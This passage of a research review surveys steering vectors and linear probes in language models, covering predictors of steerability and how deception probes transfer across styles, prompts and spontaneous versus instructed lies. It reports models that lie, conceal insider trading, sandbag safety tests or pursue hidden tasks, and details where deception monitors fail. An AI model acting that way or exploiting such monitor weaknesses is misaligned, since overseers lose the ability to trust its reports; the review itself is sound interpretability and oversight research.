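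If a researcher added the vector to the context embedding, b would be zero, the extreme case, and the logit of A relative to B would change by the same amount for every question, as in the experiment with "king" and "queen". If each letter stood for the behaviour in half of the questions, the change would be in the wrong direction for exactly half of them. A vector can promote a behaviour in this format only if later layers combine it with the question to determine which letter stands for the behaviour.

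It is less clear why the vector is still biased towards one letter after balancing. Balancing makes each letter the target equally often, but the letters' effects can still differ in size. If the effect were 4 units towards A when A is the target and 2 units towards B when B is the target, the average would still be 1 unit towards A. Later layers might also respond differently to the same vector depending on the order of the options. Tan and colleagues did not test either mechanism.

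In some datasets, the answer format (the letters and the words "Yes" and "No") accounted for much of the variation in steerability between questions. In others, most of the variation remained unexplained, so the format can't account for all the failures.

### Tests with changed prompts

A vector's effect can also depend on the instructions that come with a question. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They put it either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. For a dataset on whether a model believes that humans are watching it, the encouraging version was "You believe you are not being watched by humans."

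They ran four tests. In two, they built the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, the system prompt used to build the vector and the user's message in the test gave opposite instructions. They scaled the vectors to the same length, so that a longer vector would not have an advantage.

Datasets that were steerable with the original prompts usually remained so with the new ones. The rank correlation between the two steerabilities was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These correlations compare only the order of the datasets, so they would be just as high if every dataset's steerability had halved. Average steerability fell with the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models' steerabilities was also lower, at 0.59.

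To measure the loss, Tan and colleagues divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector built from the new prompts:

relative steerability = s(v_A on B) / s(v_B on B),

where v_A comes from prompts of type A and v_B from prompts of type B. If the transferred vector has a slope of 1.5 and the other has a slope of 2, the result is 0.75.

Vectors transferred better between prompts that led to similar behaviour without steering. As the difference in unsteered propensity grew, relative steerability tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The cosine similarity between the two prompts' vectors fell much more consistently, with rank correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. So an instruction can change the vector's direction without making the original vector much less effective. But even a weak relationship is inconvenient, since people usually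 steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

The instructions for one dataset appear to be swapped. For the belief that AI is not an existential threat, the instruction labelled as encouraging it says that AI very likely is one. This is one of 40 datasets, so it should have little effect on the overall correlations.

### Agreement between the differences

The pairs contain some evidence of whether a vector will work. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined 36 datasets from the same collection, using the same Llama model and layer. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions. At a steering strength of 1, the vectors shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

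Their first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference dᵢ and the mean difference d̄:

(1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, d̄).

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Braun reports in his thesis that both rank correlations were statistically significant.

The thesis also compares the lengths of the vectors. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as their mean. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because differences in conflicting directions partly cancel. These ratios can be converted into angles. Projecting every difference onto d̄ and averaging gives

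(1/n) Σ |dᵢ| cos(dᵢ, d̄) = |d̄|,

so if long differences count for more in the average, the average cosine similarity is |d̄| divided by the average length of the differences. This is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. Even in a dataset that steers well, a typical difference is therefore about 60° from the steering vector.

Part of the link between agreement and steerability could be due to vector length alone. Steerability is the slope per multiple of the vector, so a vector half as long will have roughly half the slope even if its direction is just as good. According to Braun, the individual differences were, if anything, longer in the more steerable datasets, so the vectors of the least steerable datasets must have been less than half as long as those of the more steerable ones. Length can't explain the anti-steerable questions, because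 shortening a vector doesn't reverse its effect. The correlation between agreement and the share of anti-steerable questions is therefore better evidence that direction matters.

### Separation along the steering direction

The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the positive and negative activations. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two class means and compute

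d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projections and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Like agreement, a higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

Even if a classifier separates the training activations, their mean difference may not steer well. When Braun projected the activations onto the direction from linear discriminant analysis, even the less steerable datasets were fully separated, which is unsurprising with so few examples. Across the datasets, d′ along this direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along the line between the means.

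A researcher can compute both d′ and agreement from the training pairs alone, before trying to steer. But both describe whole datasets, so they can't be used to identify the questions on which a vector will backfire. Braun and colleagues also give no cutoff below which to expect steering to fail.

### Seven prompt formats

Braun and colleagues tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. They tested seven combinations of three elements: a final answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. All seven prompt formats had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the others. Depending on the format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions. This figure was 9.5% to 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets. It was about half in the six least steerable, where some formats also had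 a negative effect on average.

Comparing the formats also tests whether directional agreement explains why steering works or fails. Prompts with instructions but no answer letter gave differences that agreed much more closely, probably in part because the instructions were similar in every pair. If low agreement caused steering to fail, these vectors should have worked better, but they didn't. Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but researchers can't make a vector more reliable just by rewriting the prompts until the differences agree.

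Braun instead concludes that reliability depends on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix unreliable steering. The formats mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. But every format used the same questions and the same test, so problems with either would also make them fail together.

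The results for individual questions are harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Here the correlations between formats were much more mixed, and the vectors built from worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. If steering failed on a question only because of how the model represents the behaviour in that context, it should tend to fail with every format. Instead, different formats seem to produce vectors that fail on different questions, which suggests that each vector contains something besides the behaviour.

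### Signal and noise in six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets on personality and values, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. At every layer, they computed each measure from half the questions and steerability from the other half.

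Their main measure is the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |d̄|² / (V₊ + V₋),

where V₊ is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the positive activations, and V₋ is the same for the negative ones. Unlike d′, it includes variation at right angles to the steering direction. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 0), and the variances within each class are 1 for the first number and 3 for the second. The SNR is 4/8, or 0.5, and d′ is 2. If the second variance rises to 15, the SNR falls to 0.125 and d′ stays at 2. Directional agreement would be 1 in both cases if the two members of each pair shared all of this variation, because every difference would be (2, 0).

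They also tested two more complicated measures. Manifold capacity is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which random projections of the two classes usually remain linearly separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the pair differences vary in. The table gives the range of each measure's correlation with steerability across the six models.

| Measure | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
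|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

In Bhattarai and Alhanai's results, SNR and directional agreement are about equally good predictors in practice. SNR has the highest ordinary correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation than SNR in all six, so the results don't fully support the paper's claim that SNR is the best predictor by both measures.

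Each data point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, so the correlations mix differences between layers with differences between behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted the average for each layer to isolate the differences between behaviours. The ordinary correlation between SNR and steerability was then 0.74 and the rank correlation 0.72. SNR is therefore useful for ranking behaviours, but a correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained. The results are also less certain than the number of data points suggests, because the same 38 datasets recur at every layer.

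The length of the vector is a much less reliable guide to steerability. On the personality datasets, squared length correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. Dividing the squared length by the noise raised the Llama correlations to 0.70 and 0.65. This may help explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours.

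To find out why SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the correct direction v₀:

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ.

The number α is higher on average in positive examples than in negative ones. The other directions vᵢ represent unrelated features, and only 20 to 120 of them are active in any example. Over 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference d̄ and the true direction v₀. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and it had almost no correlation with how much the feature directions overlapped. The paper infers that SNR predicts steerability because it measures how accurately d̄ recovers v₀.

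This is plausible, but the artificial data rule out the main alternatives because they always have a single correct direction and no unrelated feature that consistently accompanies it. If every positive text were also longer, the difference in length would raise the SNR while turning the vector away from v₀. The correlation is also partly built in, because widening the gap in α makes the signal stronger and the direction easier to estimate. The experiment included no language model or steering, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

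### Predicting steerability from the model's own vocabulary

All these measures use contrast pairs. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead asks whether the model can already express the concept as a next word. For each prompt, he takes the activation at some layer and scores every token with the model's unembedding vectors, as though that layer were the last. This technique is known as the logit lens. The measure is

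A = the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest score.

Computing A requires no training or steering. Billa tested it on 24 simple concepts with two possible answers and about 22 prompts for each answer, such as which continent a place is in or whether a number is odd or even. In each of five models, the highest value of A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. For continents, A reached about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, A stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

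The correlations are stronger than those for SNR, but the outcome is easier to predict because it is the probability of a single word, which the unembedding vectors determine directly. The value of A also depends heavily on whether the model answers the prompt correctly. In a separate test on facts, arithmetic and word puzzles in Gemma-2-2B, A was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on the others. The accuracy of the model's ordinary answers might therefore predict much of the same variation. The format also matters. With five concepts whose prompts and numbers of answers differed, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

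Billa distinguishes three cases. A concept may be absent from the activations, present but not directly readable with the unembedding vectors, or directly readable with them. He expects a difference of means to work only in the third case. To detect the second, he trained a small neural network to correct the activation before scoring the tokens. For capitals and countries in Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy reached 100%, compared with 28% for the logit lens.

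This doesn't prove that the model had the answer in a hidden form. The network could continue the sequence "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from the first layer onwards, but it might only have learned from its training examples that Thursday follows Wednesday. A low A also doesn't rule out steering for broader behaviours. Billa reports that a difference of means worked for refusal at a middle layer, where it separated the two classes well, and Tan and colleagues found that their vectors worked best at middle layers.

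### Which explanation is right?

Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours resist steering because their datasets are too small or poor, because the model does not represent them linearly, or because each one combines several behaviours. The multiple-choice test could also be the cause. All of these can produce the same low steerability, so telling them apart takes different experiments.

Random noise in a small dataset is the easiest cause to rule out. If the differences in the least steerable datasets are roughly equal in length and four times as long as their mean vector, the average cosine similarity between two of them is about 0.06. By the formula given earlier, the mean of 250 such differences has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the mean of an unlimited number, so more pairs of the same kind would hardly change the steering vector.

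The pairs could still have a systematic fault, since averaging keeps any confound they share. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may be the cause, although the later thesis emphasises the model's representations more. The most direct test would be to have different people write new questions about the same behaviour and use them with the same model. If steerability changed a lot, the original questions were the cause. If the new vector failed on both the old and the new questions, the cause would more likely be the concept or the steering method.

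Suppose instead that a behaviour is two behaviours, with half of the differences equal to (2, 0) and the other half to (0, 2). Their mean, (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each difference, even though the differences within each half are identical. A researcher could look for this by grouping similar differences, building a vector for each group, and testing whether it works better than the overall mean on new questions of the same kind. Braun found that the lengths of the differences form a single cluster in every dataset, but this doesn't count against there being two behaviours, because differences in two directions can have equal lengths. Tan and colleagues found two clusters of slopes, but these are not strong evidence for two behaviours, because the answer letters can produce them.

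Braun's preferred explanation is that no single direction approximates the less steerable behaviours well. The evidence is low agreement between differences, but bad pairs or mixed behaviours would also cause this. Braun did not try a more flexible method, and training one on the same pairs would be a better test. Such a method could, for example, change each activation by an amount that depends on its starting point. If it worked on new questions where the fixed vector fails, that would suggest that a single added vector was too simple. The test would need a control with arbitrary answers, because work on distributed alignment search showed that a flexible method can learn to produce almost any output.

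The multiple-choice format is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for the datasets where the answer letters account for much of the variation. Tan and colleagues compared questions where A was the target with different questions where B was the target. Asking each question twice, with the letters swapped, would separate steering's effect on the behaviour from its effect on the letter. For example, if a question's slopes were 2.5 and −0.5 in the two orders, the effect on the behaviour would be their average, 1, and the effect on the letter would be half their difference, 1.5. The question would appear anti-steerable in one order but count as steerable overall.

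Even a slope corrected in this way would measure only the choice between two letters. Tan and colleagues justify the format by citing earlier findings that multiple-choice results generally match what a model writes freely. But Bajwa and Poesio found that, for sycophancy, the best vector by a yes-or-no measure can differ from the best by ratings of written replies. Researchers could have the model write replies to the same questions with and without the vector, and have people rate each reply, to see how many of the reversals also occur in written replies.

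## Transfer to new prompts, datasets and tasks

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions that came with the questions but kept the questions and answer format the same. A direction is more useful if it also works in settings further from the pairs used to build it. The table separates four ways a setting can differ, with deception as the main example.

| What changes | Example | What success would suggest |
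|---|---|---|
| Wording | A probe built from plain prose, tested on slang | The direction doesn't depend on the tone and vocabulary of the pairs |
| Topic | A probe built from lies about cities, tested on lies about medicine | The direction doesn't depend on the subject |
| Form of the behaviour | A probe built from lies that a prompt demanded, tested on lies that nobody asked for | The model represents both forms in a similar way, and the direction captures the similarity |
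| Medium | A vector built from sentences, added while the model generates an image | The model uses the same direction for text and images |

A direction can also pass a transfer test for the wrong reason. If a prompt instructs the model to lie about both cities and medicine, a probe that detects only the instruction will transfer between the two topics.

### Early probes for truth and deception

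In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations for simple true and false statements. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers misjudged negated versions of statements from their training data. The false statement "Paris is in Germany" and the true statement "Paris is not in Germany" share nearly all their words, so a classifier that had only learned which words usually occur together would call both false.

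In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to detect deception, using instructed pairs, which attach opposite instructions to the same fact. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading and on models that deliberately underperformed in safety tests (sandbagging). These situations have little in common with short statements of fact, so the probe transferred to a new topic and a new form of deception.

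However, the probe also flagged some completely honest responses. In follow-up work, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Levy had similarly reported in 2024 that lie detectors based on the work of Zou and colleagues seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues examined how much the wording of the instructions matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 16 pairs of instructions for different types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and 34 pairs that expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. The researchers trained a probe on each pair and tested it on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B.

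Goldowsky-Dill's original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen with 50 examples from each of three datasets, averaged 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of the 16 specialised probes separately for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797.

The last figure is optimistic because they picked those probes after seeing the results. They also chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance, so the advantage is partly real. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception to be detected. Choosing the probe whose description matched the type of deception was less reliable. On artificial data for each of 16 types, the matching probe was among the best three for 8 types, although it beat the original probe for 12.

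These results don't rule out a universal probe, because the best single probe was trained on only one pair of instructions, and one trained on many pairs at once might have done better.

In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the topic of the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair's share was 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely researchers vary each factor, and here all the training texts were simple factual statements. The comparison therefore shows that more topics of this kind add little, but it didn't test the effect of more varied situations.

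The original probe did worst on a dataset in which a role or incentive pressures the model to lie about facts it knows. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answered truthfully about the 737 MAX and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

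### Changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, had four Gemma 3 models answer 1,000 questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to lie. On held-out questions in the same plain style, logistic regression probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Kumar then tested the probes on answers in eight other styles, such as formal prose, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B model, 0.609 in the 12B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. According to Kumar, the probes scored low in the larger models because those models follow style instructions more fully, which removes surface differences that the probes had relied on.

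In a second experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on the unseen styles.

| Training data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers only, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

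The table only partly supports Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data caused the collapse. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 at layer 34. Nearly nine-tenths of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 therefore came from something other than the added styles, probably the change of layer. Varied text may have helped to identify the better layer, because Kumar selected it during the second experiment. The smaller model's scores for plain training data also differ between the two experiments, and Kumar's explanation about layers covers only the larger model.

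Even so, the added styles removed most of the remaining errors. Sarcasm was the hardest unseen style, with an AUROC of about 0.93 in both models, perhaps because a sarcastic speaker means the opposite of what the words say.

### Deception or the instruction to deceive

In Kumar's data, the probe separated the two instructions almost perfectly, whether or not the model had lied. In 29–41% of the answers labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie, so it may not have deceived anyone. A probe for lies should have scored these answers lower than the real lies. In the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 1.000 for real lies and 0.998 for correct answers, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it was 0.998 and 0.999.

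As noted earlier, instructed pairs can't show whether such a probe detects an intention to deceive or only a trace of the prompt's wording.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed the difference in prompts. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, in which the model either answered a factual question truthfully as an ordinary assistant or answered it falsely in the role of someone such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one test, each response followed the prompt that had produced it. In another, both the true and the false response followed the role-play prompt, so the prompt could not reveal which was which.

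Another test used correct answers that broke an instruction and wrong answers that followed it. For example, when the model had to write the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, only the wrong answer was in brackets. The table shows how well five linear probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
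| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts and their negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, negations and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pair probe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, did worse than chance when both answers followed the same prompt. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored about the same as before, as it should if fixing the prompt works. But fixing the prompt did not separate truth from obedience, and this probe scored lowest of the five on the test of that distinction.

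Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users receive the same false information whatever the reason for it. But an actor playing a flat-earther deceives nobody in the usual sense, so a deception probe could reasonably classify such statements differently. This argument would be harder to make for the scores on the sums.

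A probe that detects an instruction to deceive has limited value for monitoring. Kumar suggests that it could reveal that a model is operating under deceptive instructions even when its answers happen to be correct. But whoever runs the model can usually read its system prompt, and lies that no prompt requested are more worrying. Such a probe may also raise false alarms when a model is asked to write fiction or play a role. A test of whether a probe detects deception should therefore include honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt, as well as honest replies to prompts that encourage lying.

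### From instructed to spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was instructed to tell with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a relevant fact and asked about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous setting, a judge model classified the replies as deceptive or not.

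A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The training pairs may explain why transfer was weaker in this direction. In the spontaneous setting, honest and deceptive replies both followed prompts with an incentive to deceive, so a probe trained on them could not rely on a difference in instructions. Luikham suggests instead that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the judge's less consistent labels kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

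Transfer was much worse when the probe had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed replies, it correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies.

For steering, the instructed directions were generally better. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication. In spontaneous scenarios, the average score rose from 6.2 without steering to 84.8 when the instructed direction was added and 45.9 when the spontaneous direction was added. Luikham also subtracted the directions in the few scenarios where the model had fabricated without an instruction. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous one. Random directions made the reply honest in 35% of cases, so merely disturbing the model can look like successful steering.

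The instructed and spontaneous directions did not need to be similar. The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the two directions had cosine similarities of only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Over the tokens of the reply, the similarities were 0.52 and 0.44. Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35 but steered at layers 19–32, so the comparison isn't exact.

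Other evidence on spontaneous deception is less encouraging. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measured how often a detector scored a deceptive response above a truthful response to the same example. The rate was between 90% and 100% for instructed lies. For spontaneous lies, it was 61% and 54% for two detectors in an 8-billion-parameter model, and 72% and 53% for two in a 70-billion-parameter model. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

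The paper cautions that the detector may not be flawed, because the lies it missed were subtle. Luikham's prompts stated the relevant fact and gave the model a reason to hide it, which probably made the lies more clear-cut. Spontaneous lies therefore vary widely, and a detector that does well on one kind may do worse on another.

### Steering towards more open reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is unfaithful if it omits something that determined the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. They took the average activation for reasoning that mentioned the cue, subtracted the average for reasoning that did not, and added the resulting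 steering vector to the model's activations while it reasoned about new questions.

The method transferred poorly between the three models tested, although new vectors were built for each one. In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The increase was 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 6 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. In Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had little effect overall.

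Within a model, the vectors were nearly interchangeable. Nguyen and colleagues took vectors from four cues on GPQA and from three datasets with the professor cue, and applied each one in settings other than its own. A vector's effect in a new setting correlated strongly with the effect of that setting's own vector (0.87 across cues, 0.97 across datasets), and only weakly with how well the vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

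The high correlations are partly due to shared noise, because both effects came from the same questions and the same unsteered answers. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Part of this drop comes from the smaller samples, so the lower correlations don't refute the pattern.

The vectors may be interchangeable because they all encode a general tendency to mention cues. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four cue vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. But the BBH vector worked on other datasets even though its direction was not similar to theirs, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model. On GPQA with the professor cue, steering made 22% of the answers start mentioning the cue and 16% stop. Comparing every vector with random ones of the same length would help separate the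 two explanations.

The result on MMLU is more convincing. Among answers that chose the cue's option, the share that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%, while the share of answers choosing that option rose only from 32% to 35%. Steering seems to have made the model more likely to mention the cue without making it much more likely to follow it. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer separately for each setting, so some of the differences between datasets could be due to the choice of layer. They also treat mentioning the cue as a sign of faithfulness, although a model could mention a cue that didn't influence its answer.

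### From sentences to images

Transfer to a new medium is not necessarily harder than transfer to new wording or a new topic, even though more changes. In the middle layers of UniAR, as reported earlier, vectors built from sentences had 84% as much effect on images as vectors built from images. In the other direction, Zeng and colleagues found that vectors built from images had 74% as much effect on text as vectors built from sentences.

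Across three models and several ranges of layers, emotion vectors transferred equally well from text to images and from images to text, with 95% of the effect of vectors built in the target medium. For size, sentence-built vectors had 112% of the effect of image-built ones on images, but image-built vectors had only 32% of the effect of sentence-built ones on text. Values above 100% don't necessarily mean that transfer was unusually strong, because image-built vectors steered images poorly in two of the models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which lowered the baseline. Vectors for left versus right failed in almost every setting, including most of those where the medium stayed the same, so their failure is little evidence about transfer.

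The successful transfers are surprising because the models' activations for text and images are far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the happy–sad vector from images and the one from sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Subtraction can explain this because it removes whatever all the images, or all the sentences, have in common.

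Across models, concepts and layers, similarity between the text and image vectors correlated only moderately with transfer (rank correlation 0.38).

Testing a vector in another medium can also show what else it contains. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from English sentences and their French translations, which should differ only in language. Adding it during image generation produced French-looking architecture, made-up words that looked French, and people with a more feminine appearance. A vector for formal language produced formal clothes. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but the model's associations with French or with formal language changed along with the language.

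### What more varied pairs can fix

In the deception probes' worst failures, an attribute that accompanied honesty in the training data accompanied dishonesty in the new data. The probes therefore ranked many answers in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of formal and informal texts. In the test with square brackets, this attribute was probably obedience.

Adding training examples in which the true answer disobeys the prompt would weaken the link between truth and obedience, much as negated statements weakened the link between truth and text probability. More topics alone would leave truth and obedience linked. The training data for the last probe in the table from von Klinski and colleagues include prompts that order the model to answer wrongly, with every answer labelled by whether it is true.

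That probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because its training data was designed to remove this confound. Its score of 0.976 on role-play with a shared prompt is better evidence of generalisation, since the training data contained no role-play characters. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the largest training set in the study (129,776 responses) but the lowest score on obedience. The relationships between attributes in the training data seem to matter more than the amount of data.

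However, researchers can only balance attributes they know about. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on tests of three suspected confounds, including obedience, but scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt. At least one other confound is probably involved.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across broader categories in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's, and on statements made after a request to play a dishonest person, where telling the truth goes against the request. A probe trained on all these categories worked well on every one, which shows that a shared direction exists. But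 because the training data included examples of every category in the test, the result doesn't show that a probe trained on varied data will work on a new kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues could explain almost all of the differences in transfer with a modified cosine similarity. For a probe a from one dataset and a probe b trained on the test dataset, it is

a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But if the first number has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the modified similarity is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

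This formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since b is accurate there, a probe with similar scores should do well too. Researchers can use the measure to explain a success or failure after the fact, but they need labelled examples from the new setting to compute it.

Broader training may also help detection more than steering. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the shared direction made its performance slightly worse.

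In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of varied training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, including deception games, false reports about tool use, and honest or dishonest replies to questions such as "Did you answer accurately?". They tested their probes on AI agents that pursued a hidden task while working on an ordinary one. The best probe's AUROC was 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best monitors that read the agents' actions as text (0.977 and 0.976).

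In a separate test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the transcripts had the same structure. With a threshold set on the original kind of data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

These results are much better than those of the instructed-pair probes, but the probes differ in more than the variety of their data. The strongest probe is a small neural network that combines many tokens and layers, so its success doesn't show that one linear direction would transfer as well. The probes also use a counterfactual pair at test time. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model about its behaviour, insert "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, and subtract one probe score from the other. As in Merin's experiment with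 copied digits, the subtraction removes much of what the two versions have in common.

Their test of scale drew equally from all 28 families and varied the total number of examples. Performance improved with more examples, but the test measured only the effect of quantity, since the number of families stayed fixed. Testing the effect of variety would mean keeping the number of examples constant, changing the number of families, and scoring each probe on a family it wasn't trained on.

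## How a concept's direction changes between layers

Researchers compute most directions from the activations of a single layer, and the same sentence pairs give a different vector at each layer. They therefore have to choose a layer, and a vector that works there may fail a few layers later. The strongest probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested instead combines activations from many layers.

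### Why the vector turns

Each layer adds something to the residual stream, and it usually adds different things to positive and negative texts. Let d̄ be the mean difference at one layer, and let u be the average amount the next layer adds to the positive texts minus the average amount it adds to the negative ones. The mean difference at the next layer is then

d̄_next = d̄ + u.

If u is parallel to d̄, only the length of the vector changes. Otherwise, the vector turns. For example, if d̄ is (2, 0) and u is (0, 1.15), the new vector is (2, 1.15), which is 30° from the old one.

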